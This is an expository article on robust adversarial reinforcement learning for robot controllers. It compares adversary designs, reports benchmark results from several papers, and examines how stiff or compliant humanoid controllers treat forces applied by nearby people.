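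The H∞ version of the game credits the controller for the pushes it has to withstand, and larger errors draw larger pushes. Against the fixed push of 0.190x, this credit lowers the best gain from 0.784 to 0.758. The controller tolerates slightly more error because the pushes that error draws count against its opponent. A wind that followed the same law would produce the same gain if the designer gave the same bonus for enduring it, even though the behavior looks a little like baiting.

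The distinction would be harder to draw if the adversary had a fixed stock of force for the whole episode. The remaining stock would be a state, and a protagonist that could track it might learn to provoke wasteful pushes early on. Reach, payoff and perception would then all hold, though only weakly, since the only harm to the adversary would be running out of force. An adversary whose network had a memory would raise the same difficulty. The 2017 adversary has a limit on each push but not on the total force it uses, and its network has no memory between steps.

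### What the adversary learns, and where it ends up

The adversary meets all three conditions. It has reach because its forces move the walker, payoff because it earns reward only through the protagonist's failure, and perception because it receives the complete state. In some later work, it receives more information than the protagonist does. For example, *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid and gives the adversary everything the walking policy observes, plus all the "privileged" information, which is available in the simulator but not from the robot's sensors.

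So adversarial training does produce one harmful policy. What becomes of it depends on the set-up.

In the 2017 method, the adversary is useful only in simulation, because its outputs are outside forces on the robot's body, which no motor can apply. Other adversaries, such as Tessler and colleagues', issue ordinary motor commands. Somebody could load one of these onto the robot by mistake, and it would then steer the robot toward falling over.

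Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, keep the adversary as a testing tool. Their two players take turns driving one car around a simulated racetrack. The protagonist drives for ten steps and the adversary for one, and both choose from the same nine combinations of steering and speed. The protagonist earns small rewards for progress along the road and loses 2.5 when the car gets stuck or damaged. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's.

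Both players also take risk into account. Ten parallel branches of a network estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the variance among their estimates is the measure of risk. The protagonist subtracts a tenth of that variance from an action's value and the adversary adds a tenth, so the protagonist avoids uncertain outcomes while the adversary seeks them. The adversary joins only after 550,000 steps. When Pan and colleagues introduced it too early, the protagonist couldn't earn any reward.

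The frozen-adversary argument appears here in a different form. The protagonist values its last action before handing over the car by adding up the reward collected during the adversary's turn and continuing from the state in which it gets the car back. It treats the adversary's turn as a consequence of that action, as it would a skid. Pan and colleagues note that each player learns only from its own experience and so changes the transition dynamics for the other.

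After training, they tested each car in normal driving, with one random action for every ten of its own, and with one action by a trained adversary for every ten. The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, taking the best result for each method. Values closer to zero are better.

| How the car trained | Normal driving | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, single estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
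| Undisturbed, ten estimates | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Learned adversary, both players sensitive to risk | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last column favours the cars that trained with an adversary, since they had practised against the same sort of opponent. The middle column is more persuasive because the cars that trained with random actions should have had the advantage there, yet they still crashed more. The 2017 experiments lacked this comparison with random disturbance. Without the risk terms, however, the adversary made normal driving somewhat worse.

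In one recorded run, the trained adversary steers a car from the top row of the table to the right until it hits the wall. Random actions can't do this, because a crash takes many steps in one direction. The adversary has therefore learned a real skill, but that skill is wrecking the car it is driving. Engineers can use such a policy for crash tests and leave it out of the car afterwards.

### Two halves of one robot

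The adversary can't be left out when it controls the robot's arms. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, train one policy for the legs of a full-size Unitree H1-2 humanoid and another for the waist and arms. The legs must follow speed commands while the arms move, and the arms must copy recorded human movements while the legs walk. Each half unavoidably disturbs the other.

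Shi and colleagues formulate the problem as two zero-sum games. The upper body earns the negative of the legs' reward in one game, and the roles are reversed in the other. In practice, without constraints, the upper body learned to end episodes early or to hit the robot's own legs. Writing rules against such tricks took a lot of work, and the legs could exploit flaws in the reward. Solving both games would also have required a separate pair of policies for each.

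Shi and colleagues dropped the hostile reward and the arm policy that had learned to hit the legs, but kept the disturbance. While the legs train, the upper-body policy is frozen and given difficult movements to copy. The program ranks recorded movements by how long the robot stays up while performing them, starts with mild versions of the easy ones, and moves on when the average survival time reaches 80 per cent of the maximum. Then the upper body trains while the legs are frozen and given increasingly demanding speed commands. Each half is rewarded only for its own task, and both are used on the real robot.

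Legs from the third round of training stayed up in 97.2 per cent of the hardest simulated trials, compared with 87.4 per cent for legs from the first round. Neither fell in the easiest trials. All of these trials used arms from later rounds. Some of the gain may come from the third-round legs having trained for longer.

The same trials provide a rare measurement of how a controller treats the thing that has been disturbing it. The legs can affect the upper body by jolting the trunk, and they can perceive it because their inputs include the arm joints. A violent arm swing threatens the legs' balance, and nothing in their reward protects the arms' task, so the legs might earn more reward by disrupting the swing. If training had taught them to do that, the arms should have copied their target movements less accurately when attached to legs from later rounds. Instead, the arms became more accurate.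 In the hardest trials, the average error at key points of the upper body fell from 5.4 centimetres with first-round legs to 4.6 centimetres with third-round legs.

That is mildly reassuring, but unlike opponents, the robot's two halves both lose when it falls. Steadier legs also give the arms a steadier base, which may account for the whole improvement.

*HAFO* (2025) describes a related humanoid whose legs are trained under adversarial upper-body movements and frequent random pushes. An upper-body policy is trained at the same time, and it also has its own task, with movements drawn from recordings of people.

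### Other ways of keeping score

Besides takeover, Tessler and colleagues study *action noise*, in which the robot always carries out a weighted average of the two commands, with weight 1 − α on the protagonist's and α on the adversary's. They liken takeover to a sudden shove and action noise to a steady force such as extra weight. With α at 0.1, both versions beat ordinary training on most of the simulated robots they tested, even without any disturbance, though takeover did worse on the pendulum.

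In a further experiment, they kept the adversary out of the robot's practice and used it only to calculate the updates. Most of the benefit remained with action noise, but not with takeover. So, at least with action noise, a controller can become more robust with hardly any experience of being attacked. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, keep the blend but adjust α during training, because a large α hurt normal performance on some tasks and a small one gave less protection when masses changed. None of these changes gives the adversary a state of its own, and neither do later objectives that use ratios of returns, the worst few of several adversaries, or adversaries with bounded rationality.

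Regret is a more interesting case. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, add a third learner, the *antagonist*, which attempts the same task as the protagonist under the same conditions but in a separate run. The adversary chooses the conditions, which can be the walls of a maze or extra forces on a robot. With U for return and θ for the conditions, all three learn from

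$$\text{Regret}=U^{\theta}(\text{antagonist})-U^{\theta}(\text{protagonist})$$

The adversary and the antagonist are rewarded for high regret, and the protagonist is rewarded for low regret. If the adversary makes the task impossible, both the antagonist and the protagonist fail, regret is zero, and the adversary gets no reward. It gets the most reward from conditions that the antagonist can handle but the protagonist can't yet.

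Dennis and colleagues tested this on a one-legged hopper, with an adversary that added torques at the joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own over 300 rounds. An adversary that minimised the hopper's return then drove that return to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The adversary that maximised regret kept the task solvable, and the resulting controllers coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

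The protagonist's reward here goes up when the antagonist fails. But the protagonist's actions don't affect the antagonist's run, so it can't learn to cause that failure. Its only incentive is to do its own task well.

The table shows whether the protagonist meets the three conditions in each arrangement. The last row represents contests such as sumo, where a robot earns reward for beating an opponent that has a body.

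| Arrangement | Reach: can it change the other's state? | Payoff: does it gain if the other is worse off? | Perception: can it sense the other's state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing force | No, the force has no state | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Turns at the wheel of one car | No, the only state is the shared car's | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Action takeover | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
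| Action noise | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Regret | No, the antagonist is in a separate run | Yes | No |
| Two halves of one robot, each with its own task | Yes | Possibly, if the other half's movements upset it | Yes |
| Win or lose | Yes | Yes, directly | Usually |

Regret and win-or-lose rewards are more similar than they look. If the protagonist and antagonist ran on the same track and could sense each other, the same regret formula would reward the protagonist for tripping the antagonist.

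## What controllers trained this way do better and worse

A bodiless adversary gives the protagonist nobody to act against, but its pushes still change how the protagonist moves. Researchers measure that change by return (or its opposite, cost), how often the robot falls, how closely it follows a commanded speed or movement, and how often it crosses difficult ground. They do not test the finished controller beside a second agent, so their results show how well it performs its own task but not how it would treat anyone else. A few experiments also show whether the controller copes by bracing or by giving way, which would matter to someone standing next to it.

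### Making the adversary pay for force

The 2017 method limits the adversary's force but charges nothing for using it, so the adversary can still overwhelm the protagonist. The remedy that Lee and Lee propose, *cost-to-disturbance ratio training*, keeps the limit but also makes the adversary account for the force it uses. It scores the controller μ and the adversary ν by

$$J(\mu,\nu)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\right]}$$

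Here w_t is the adversary's force, γ is the discount factor, and c_t is the cost of step t, which adds up the errors in position and angle and the effort of correcting them. Training adjusts the controller to reduce the ratio and the adversary to increase it. H∞ control uses a similar ratio for the worst possible disturbance. Lee and Lee use the current adversary's disturbance instead, so they claim no H∞ guarantee.

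Suppose gentle pushes with a total energy of 1 lead to a cost of 10, and doubling every push raises the energy to 4. If the cost then rises to 30, the ratio of cost to energy drops from 10 to 7.5, so the adversary scores better with gentle pushes. If the harder pushes topple the robot and the cost jumps to 50, the ratio rises to 12.5, so the adversary scores better with harder pushes. An adversary scored on cost alone would push harder in both cases. Once the robot has fallen, even harder pushes add energy but hardly any cost, so the adversary has no reason to increase its force further.

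For training, Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into a difference. The adversary then gains from a bigger push only if the push raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. Without adjustment, the ratio would become enormous if the adversary hardly pushed, because the task has some cost even without any pushes. The algorithm therefore adds 1 to each of the two totals it divides by, so very small pushes are barely penalized.

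The controller could in principle gain by baiting the adversary into wasting force, as with the bonus in the H∞ game. Lee and Lee leave this possible gain out of the controller's update, so the controller learns only to reduce its own cost.

They tested the method on two simulated machines, a cart balancing one pole and a cart balancing a pole with a second pole hinged on top. For the double pendulum, an episode ends with a penalty when the tip drops to 1 metre. They compared their method with six others: no disturbance, random masses, random pushes, the 2017 adversary, and Tessler and colleagues' action takeover and action noise. Each method produced 20 controllers. For the tests, Lee and Lee removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force, or changed the masses. These are the average costs on the double pendulum, where the adversary's limit during training was 5:

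| Constant sideways force | Ratio training | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (2017 adversary) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (2017 adversary) |

The ratio-trained controllers never fell at forces up to 2, and fell in 8 per cent of episodes at a force of 4. Excluding random pushes, the other methods had fall rates of 54 to 100 per cent at that force. At a force of 6, every method did badly, and the ratio-trained controllers' remaining advantage is marginal given the variation between training runs.

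The method did not help on the single pendulum. Its cost in calm conditions was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for controllers trained undisturbed, and under the strongest force it did worse than both undisturbed training and training with the 2017 adversary. Results varied so much between runs that these differences could be chance. Lee and Lee suggest that an unregulated adversary does less damage on a machine that recovers easily, so the ratio has less to repair. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in whether a fall ends the episode, and Lee and Lee leave the explanation to future work.

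### Attacking only at weak moments

*Keep on Going* trains the G1 humanoid against a *selective attack policy*, which can attack only a limited number of times. At each step, the policy's network determines whether to attack. An attack slightly alters the robot's sensor readings and motor commands but applies no outside force.

Ideally the adversary would have a fixed budget of attacks per episode. The developers replaced this hard limit with a charge λ for each attack, so that the adversary maximises

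$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\right]-\lambda\sum_t b_t$$

where R̂ rewards it for the robot's failures and b_t is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 otherwise. A high charge restricts it to the few moments when an attack does most harm. In one recorded run, the robot walks across flat ground towards a staircase. The adversary attacks a few times as the robot gets ready to climb, and the robot falls.

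Raising λ, the penalty on the adversary for attacking, from 0.001 to 0.1 made attacks less frequent and the controller better. Above 0.1, attacks became so rare that the controller got worse again. Controllers trained against an adversary that attacked at every step lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than controllers trained with domain randomisation. Constant attacks seem to teach the robot to move as if it were always about to fall.

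The main comparison was with domain randomisation that altered the same quantities within the same limits. In simulation, the two methods hardly differed under random disturbance: the randomised controllers succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials and the selectively attacked ones in 97.4 per cent. Under the learned attack, the rates were 0 and 95.7 per cent, but only one of the two had practised against such attacks. The trials on the physical robot are more informative because no adversary took part in them. Each percentage comes from 50 trials:

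| Ground | Success, domain randomisation | Success, selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from about 65 to 90 per cent. The developers report this as a 40 per cent improvement, which is relative to the lower figure. In another trial, the robot had to copy a two-minute dance. The randomised controller lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished the dance, with about a third less tracking error.

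On real hardware, controllers trained against learned attacks did much better than those trained against random ones. However, the adversarial training started from a controller that could already walk, so some of the gain may come from longer training if the other controllers weren't trained for as long.

### An adversary that learns too fast

Charging for force or for attacks restrains the adversary throughout training. Another approach is to begin with a clumsy adversary and let it improve only as fast as the protagonist can keep up. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, borrow a model from game theory in which players sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer of them when the mistakes are costly. Their adversary picks a push w in state s with probability

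$$\nu(w\mid s)\propto \exp\left(-J(s,w)/\alpha\right)$$

where J(s, w) is the return that the protagonist can expect after the push and α is called the *temperature*. Suppose the adversary has two possible pushes, and one costs the protagonist 10 points more than the other. At a temperature of 1,000, the adversary picks the more harmful push 50.2 per cent of the time, which is almost a coin toss. At a temperature of 10 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at 1 practically always.

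Training starts at a high temperature. In each round, the program draws several temperatures from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution as far towards zero as it can without the protagonist's expected return dropping below a set threshold. The protagonist receives the current temperature as an extra input, which indicates roughly how accurate its opponent is. The 2017 protagonist didn't have this information. The temperature stays fixed during an episode, and the protagonist can't change it.

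Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated tasks with deliberately strong disturbances. They froze each finished controller, trained a new adversary against it, and measured how well it held up. They also tested the controllers with no adversary but altered physical properties, such as mass and friction. The figures are relative to controllers that trained with no adversary at all:

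| Training | Against a new adversary | With altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Adversary's force limit rises gradually | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Adversary's temperature falls gradually | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The 2017 method did worse than no adversarial training on the kind of test it was meant to prepare for, presumably because the strong forces kept its protagonists from learning the tasks well. In the original results, by contrast, adversarially trained policies held up better against new adversaries. Gradually raising the adversary's force didn't help either, even with the same automatic schedule. It seems that the early pushes need to be poorly aimed, not just weak.

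### Caution, and one opponent's habits

A controller trained against an adversary can be robust but too cautious. In *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), a simulated worm-like robot has to crawl forwards as fast as possible. The controller drives four joints at the head end, and the adversary drives two to four in the tail. Controllers trained against an unrestrained adversary crawled about equally well under weak and strong disturbance, but they were slow throughout. Controllers trained only with mild noise were fast under that noise but did badly when the disturbance grew.

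Part of the problem is that minimax training optimises the controller against the single worst opponent, however unlikely. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train against ten adversaries and maximise the average return over the worst three. Suppose a walker earns 2,000 points against every adversary with a slow shuffle. With a longer stride, it earns 1,500 against one unlikely adversary and at least 3,500 against each of the others. The minimax goal favours the shuffle, while averaging over the worst three favours the stride, which scores at least 2,833.

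Training against several adversaries also makes the protagonist less likely to overfit to one of them. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training against a population of adversaries in 2020. According to Dong and colleagues, the 2020 method picks an opponent at random from the population, so the protagonist in effect maximises its average return over all of them. They argue that this gives too little weight to the dangerous adversaries.

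Dong and colleagues prove that, if training worked perfectly, the worst of ten adversaries could not force a lower return than a single adversary could. In practice, a single adversary that improves by small steps can get stuck on a mediocre attack, and ten starting from different places are less likely to all get stuck. Dong and colleagues make this argument more precise for adversaries drawn at random and then left fixed. If each draw has a one-in-ten chance of landing close enough to the worst adversary, 29 draws will include such an adversary with 95 per cent probability. But nobody knows the real chance for a walking robot, and the adversaries in the experiments learn instead of staying fixed.

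The table gives their results with TRPO, the learning algorithm used in the 2017 experiments. Returns are normalised, and the figures after the slash come from tests against new adversaries trained against each frozen controller.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Population of ten | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, calm / attacked | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
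| HalfCheetah, calm / attacked | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2D, calm / attacked | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

Training against the worst three adversaries gave the best protection on all three robots and barely lowered returns in calm conditions. On Walker2D, training against a single adversary or the whole population gave no protection against a new attacker, and training against the population halved the return in calm conditions. That drop may be due to the learning algorithm, because the population-trained walker reached 0.90 in calm conditions when Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, another standard algorithm. With PPO, training against a single adversary also did as well as training against the worst three on Hopper (0.88 and 0.87 under attack). So the advantage of training against the worst three depends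 on both the robot and the learning algorithm.

### Where random disturbance does as well

Many of these tests only compare one adversary with another or with no disturbance. Random disturbance is a harder comparison, and it is easier to produce and control than a learned adversary. Lee and Lee tested two versions of it, and the learned adversary did not always do better.

On the single pendulum, training against the 2017 adversary made no measurable difference under a constant push. At the strongest force, the cost was 28.5 with the adversary and 28.8 without any disturbance in training. Training with randomised masses gave the lowest cost in the hardest mass test, 11.8, compared with 16.7 for ratio training and 21.9 for the 2017 adversary. But the controllers trained with randomised masses had the highest cost of all under the strongest push.

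On the double pendulum, controllers trained with random pushes did better than those trained against the 2017 adversary in calm conditions, under constant forces of up to 2, and in eight of the nine combinations of masses. Ratio training did better than random pushes at every force. Averaged over the altered masses, ratio training had a cost of 0.89 and random pushes 1.28, but this difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, ratio training did badly, with a cost of 6.17, and Tessler and colleagues' action takeover did best, with a cost of 1.65.

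The random pushes may also have been a weak form of disturbance. Lee and Lee drew a new force at every step, and such forces largely cancel each other out. Kobayashi noticed this with the simulated worm, whose tail hardly moved under independent random twists even when he made them stronger. He therefore tested his controllers with slowly drifting noise instead. A random push that lasted for several steps might have narrowed the gap on the double pendulum. On the single pendulum, the forces also differed in strength, since the random force had a standard deviation of 3 while the adversary's could never exceed 2.5.

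The humanoid trials remain the best evidence that training with a learned adversary can work better than training with random disturbances on a real robot. Pan and colleagues' comparison with random actions on simulated cars also suggests that a learned adversary is better. The advantage is much less certain for altered masses, and handling them is a large part of what robust training is for.

### Bracing and giving way

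Preparing for an adversary made the controller stiffer in the hand-worked game, and some robots respond in a similar way. Reddi and colleagues put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where the adversary could blow wind across part of the route. The robot settled on a poor policy under the 2017 method, but with the gradually sharpening adversary it learned to anchor one leg against the ground and move towards the goal with the other three. It could then withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

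A real four-legged robot learned to do the opposite. Kobayashi trained it on data from the robot itself, without a simulator. A neural network learned to predict the robot's next state and reward, and the controller used these predictions to plan 12 steps ahead, 20 times a second. The controller chose the robot's stride length and the stiffness of its legs in the horizontal directions.

The adversary's pushes were virtual. The program added an imaginary horizontal force in the robot's leg controller, so the legs moved as though somebody had pushed the body. The adversary was rewarded for pushes that made the network's predictions wrong, not directly for toppling the robot. To limit the pushes, the program compared a prediction that included the push with one that left it out. When the two differed by more than a set tolerance, the adversary reduced its pushes towards mild noise. During earlier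 debugging, an excessive push had tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

Training lasted 80 minutes of the robot's internal time, and the pushes stayed mild for about the first half. Kobayashi then tested the controller versions from 0, 40 and 80 minutes with periodic virtual pushes of about 30 newtons and about 150 newtons, the larger of which is nearly equal to the robot's weight.

The untrained controller failed both tests. After 40 minutes of training, the robot stiffened its legs against the small push and stood still. Under the large push it softened its legs, but it still tried to stay in place and lost its balance. After 80 minutes it handled the small push much the same way, except for some slight steps backwards. Under the large push it softened its legs and walked in the direction of the force. It did the same when a person pulled on its body.

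The strong adversary can't have caused the softer legs, because the robot had already softened them by 40 minutes, after training almost entirely on mild noise. The walking appeared later. Stronger pushes are a likely cause, but the controller had also had twice as much practice by then, and Kobayashi did not train a second robot for 80 minutes with mild noise alone. Return under the large push rose modestly, from 682 to 703. When he extended training to 120 minutes, the disturbances grew again and the robot lost its balance more often, because the mechanism meant to restrain the adversary reacted too slowly.

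The reward also encouraged the robot to yield. At every step, it could earn up to 1 point each for staying in place and for keeping the horizontal forces on its legs low. Short strides and soft legs earned up to 0.1 points each. An episode ended early if the robot moved too far or the forces became too large. The robot could stand still and keep the forces low under a small push, but under a push close to its own weight, it had to trade one off against the other.

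Penalizing effort would not be enough to produce this behaviour in the hand-worked game. Doubling the penalty on corrections there lowers the ordinary optimal gain from 0.618 to 0.5, but an adversary with γ² = 4 still raises it to 0.781. The machine in that game can respond to a push only by correcting more or less strongly. Kobayashi's robot could also move its feet, and its reward favoured going along with a strong push. The robot in the windy maze had to reach a goal, so being carried along by the wind would have reduced its reward.

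## What happens when the force comes from a person

Kobayashi's four-legged robot moved with a person who pulled on it, partly because its reward favoured low forces on the legs. Rewarding a controller only for following a planned motion does not encourage it to give way. One person might take a humanoid's arm to steer it through a doorway, another might grip the arm to stop it hitting a shelf, and a third might shove the robot for fun. If the controller's inputs describe only the robot's own body, it detects the same error in each case, an arm out of position. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoftMimic* that controllers trained to follow a motion rigidly correct such errors with large, uncontrolled forces, even when contact with a person caused the error.

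The usual equations of motion don't distinguish a person's force from any other. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts human touch in the same disturbance term as loads, friction and errors in the assumed masses. Treating forces and modelling errors alike lets training against pushes prepare a robot for a leg heavier than assumed, but the controller may also resist a person's helping hand as if it were that extra weight.

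### How hard the machine pushes back

The hand-worked game shows how much resistance robust training can add. If a person leans on the machine with a steady force w, it drifts until its correction kx equals the push, coming to rest at x = w/k. It moves 1.62w with the ordinary gain of 0.618 and 1.32w with the robust minimax gain of 0.758, about 18 per cent less. Once at rest, the machine pushes back on the person with the same force w under either gain.

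The result is different when a person holds the machine at a fixed distance d from its target, as when someone restrains a robot's arm or is caught between the arm and a wall. The person must then supply a force of kd, which is 0.62d for the ordinary controller and 0.76d for the minimax one, about 23 per cent more. The design contains no term for a person, and the extra force comes entirely from preparing for disturbances.

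Some recent controllers estimate the disturbance and cancel it. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this on a four-legged robot. It combines the effects of pushes, loads and weakened motors into one estimated torque per joint, then subtracts that torque from the motor command. After a sideways push of 80 newtons, the robot recovered in 65 per cent less time than with one comparison controller and 76 per cent less than with another.

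In the hand-worked game, the equivalent is u = −kx − ŵ, where ŵ is the disturbance measured on the previous step. Under a steady push, the machine now returns all the way to its target while the person is still leaning on it. If the person instead holds it at distance d, the error never goes away. The measured disturbance is the force the person used to cancel the machine's last correction, so each correction is larger than the one before. With a gain of 0.758, the machine pushes with 0.76d, then 1.52d, then 2.27d, and so on up to its motors' limit. If the person lets go at the third step, the machine jumps back by 2.27d and overshoots its target by 1.27d.

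Under Han and colleagues' equations, a similar build-up occurs if someone holds a leg away from the posture the policy commands. The policy also receives the disturbance estimate, so it might prevent the build-up by commanding a different posture.

Balance limits how hard a real humanoid can keep pushing. *Brace Yourself* (Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that a Unitree G1 standing unsupported could sustain at most 13.5 newtons with one hand, roughly the weight of 1.4 kilograms. With its other hand braced against its surroundings, it reached 60 newtons. These limits apply to sustained pushes, not to blows, whose force also depends on the arm's speed and mass.

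### A robot thrashing on a tether

In May 2025 a video circulated of a humanoid robot flailing its arms and legs close to two people working on it. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree H1, which is 180 centimetres tall, weighs 47 kilograms and can produce a joint torque of 360 newton-metres. Half a metre from the joint, that torque produces a force of 720 newtons, about the weight of an adult.

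A tether held the robot's head to a stand when it started up. New Atlas, citing a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs, suggested that the tether had upset the robot's sense of balance, so that it registered a fall and made violent corrections. New Atlas also raised the possibility that the handlers had run a program that misfired. The article doesn't report that Unitree confirmed any explanation, and nothing shows that the robot's controller had trained against an adversary.

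Experiments with another robot make the first explanation more plausible. *HAFO* reports that a comparison controller, tested on a G1 hanging from ropes, treated the ropes' normal swinging as instability and made emergency movements that caused violent oscillations. This shows that a suspended humanoid can thrash about without any hostile aim, but not that the H1 did so for the same reason.

A small change to the hand-worked game shows how corrections can make errors grow. Suppose that, on a rope, each correction moves the machine three times as far as it did in training, so that x′ = x + 3u. With the ordinary gain, each error is −0.85 times the last, so the machine swings from side to side but settles down. With the minimax gain, the factor is −1.27, so each correction overshoots by more than the original error and the swings grow. The same higher gain had kept the machine stable when its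 errors grew faster than the model predicted. This isn't a model of the H1, whose tether may have acted differently.

HAFO's own controller trained with a simulated spring and damper that pulled on the robot's body. While the spring was pulling, the reward included extra penalties for large torques, fast joint movements and abrupt changes of command. The penalty for standing at the wrong height applied only when the spring was slack. A suspended robot therefore got more reward for hanging nearly still than for trying to regain its normal stance. In simulated suspension tests, the developers' measure of how sharply the commands changed was 0.38 for the full system and 4.52 for a version without the force training. The finished controller could also start up on the real G1 as it hung from a rope.

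### Controllers that sense the force

A robot that can sense an outside force could use that information to give way, but many developers use it to make the robot hold its position better. Lyu and colleagues estimate the combined disturbance without force sensors, using the robot's movements, its motor commands and a model of its body. They give the policy this estimate as an extra input. In simulation, they trained the policy with forces of up to 40 newtons and tested it with pulls of up to 60 newtons on the torso. It kept to its commanded speed and direction better than a policy without the estimate, especially under the stronger pulls.

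Lyu and colleagues also tested the policy on a real G1. When the robot carried weights of 1 to 4 kilograms in one hand, it leaned away from the load and walked straighter than the comparison robot. In another test, an operator pulled on its torso and shoulder while it was commanded to stand still. It resisted more strongly than the comparison robot and shifted its whole posture against the pull. The researchers rightly count this as greater robustness, but it also makes the robot harder for the operator to move.

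The estimate lags behind a sudden push, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. At the setting used on the real robot, it takes a third of a second to cover about 63 per cent of a sudden change, and a smoothing filter adds further delay. A slow pull gives the estimate time to catch up, so the robot's resistance may match the force of a guiding hand better than that of a quick shove.

HAFO's hand-force tests had a similar aim. With 50 newtons on each hand in simulation, the upper-body joints were off target by an average of 0.46 radians, or about 26 degrees. For a comparison controller that did not adjust the arms in response to the force, the error was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Keeping the arms on target helps a robot carry a box, but it would also make the arms harder for a person to move aside.

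In *FAME*, Pudasaini, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on standing. They apply forces from all directions to a simulated humanoid's hands and give its controller a learned summary of those forces and of the arms' posture. The robot stayed standing in 73.84 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 51.40 per cent for a controller that had the gradually harder training but not the summary, and 29.44 per cent for the basic controller. They also tested the controller on a full-size Unitree humanoid, with a load on one arm and then on both.

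These results concern balance and following commands, and don't measure how much force a person would feel. The same kind of disturbance estimate could help a robot yield if the reward favoured yielding. Lyu and colleagues mention penalising the estimated disturbance at the hands to encourage compliant pushing and pulling, but leave this to future work.

### Training a humanoid to give way

Margolis and colleagues tested how much the reward matters by exposing two kinds of controller for the G1 to the same distribution of outside forces in training. They rewarded the stiff controller for keeping to the original motion. They rewarded the compliant one for letting a pushed hand move to

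$$p_{\text{des}}=p_{\text{ref}}+\frac{F}{K}$$

where p_ref is the hand's planned position, F is the outside force and K is a stiffness that the user chooses. A push of 20 newtons should move the hand 20 centimetres at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, but only 2 centimetres at 1,000. Before training, a separate program works out how the rest of the body should move so that the robot keeps its feet in place and its balance. The controller isn't told the force and has to infer it from the robot's joints and movements.

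In simulation, the stiff controller had a stiffness of about 550 newtons per metre. The compliant one followed the stiffness the user set, from 40 to 1,000 newtons per metre. At those values, a person holding the hand 10 centimetres from its planned position would feel about 55 newtons from the stiff robot and 4 newtons from the compliant one at its softest. The real difference may be larger, because the stiff robot shuffles its feet when pushed, which lowers its measured stiffness.

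At its soft setting, the compliant controller greatly reduced the force of simulated collisions with a wall, a table and a misplaced box, in some cases by nearly half. But it was less accurate in undisturbed motion. Average joint error rose from 5.2 to 11.1 degrees on a demanding dance, though it hardly changed for walking. Training with the same pushes had produced either a stiff robot or an adjustable one, depending on the reward. Margolis and colleagues also prepared the compliant motions in advance, so the reward was not the only difference. A version without those motions still learned to yield, but less accurately.

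Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, set a limit on force directly. They model the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands as if springs were pulling them towards their target positions, and cap the pull at a chosen limit:

$$f_{\text{limited}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau_{\text{safe}}}{\|f\|}\right)f$$

Here f is the spring force and τ_safe is the limit. With a limit of 10 newtons and a spring stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the force reaches 10 newtons when the hand is 5 centimetres from its target. At 20 centimetres it is still 10 newtons, whereas an uncapped spring would pull with 40. Training rewards the robot for moving as this model predicts and for keeping contact forces close to the predicted ones. The limit is an input to the controller, so an operator can change it after training.

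The simulated contacts include surfaces that the robot presses against and outside forces that steer its arms towards postures recorded from people. These outside forces imitate a guiding hand fairly well. Lu and colleagues compared the resulting controller with one trained without pushes and another trained with pushes of up to 30 newtons on its hands. On a real G1, they used a handheld gauge to measure the peak force needed to move the arm at the wrist. In simulation, they measured the force at the hand when something pulled the robot out of a hug.

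| Training | Peak force to move the real arm | Force at the hand in a simulated hug |
|---|---|---|
| No pushes | 24.59 N | above 20 N |
| Pushes of up to 30 N | 51.14 N | above 13 N |
| Compliant, limit set to 10 N | about 10 N | about 10 N |

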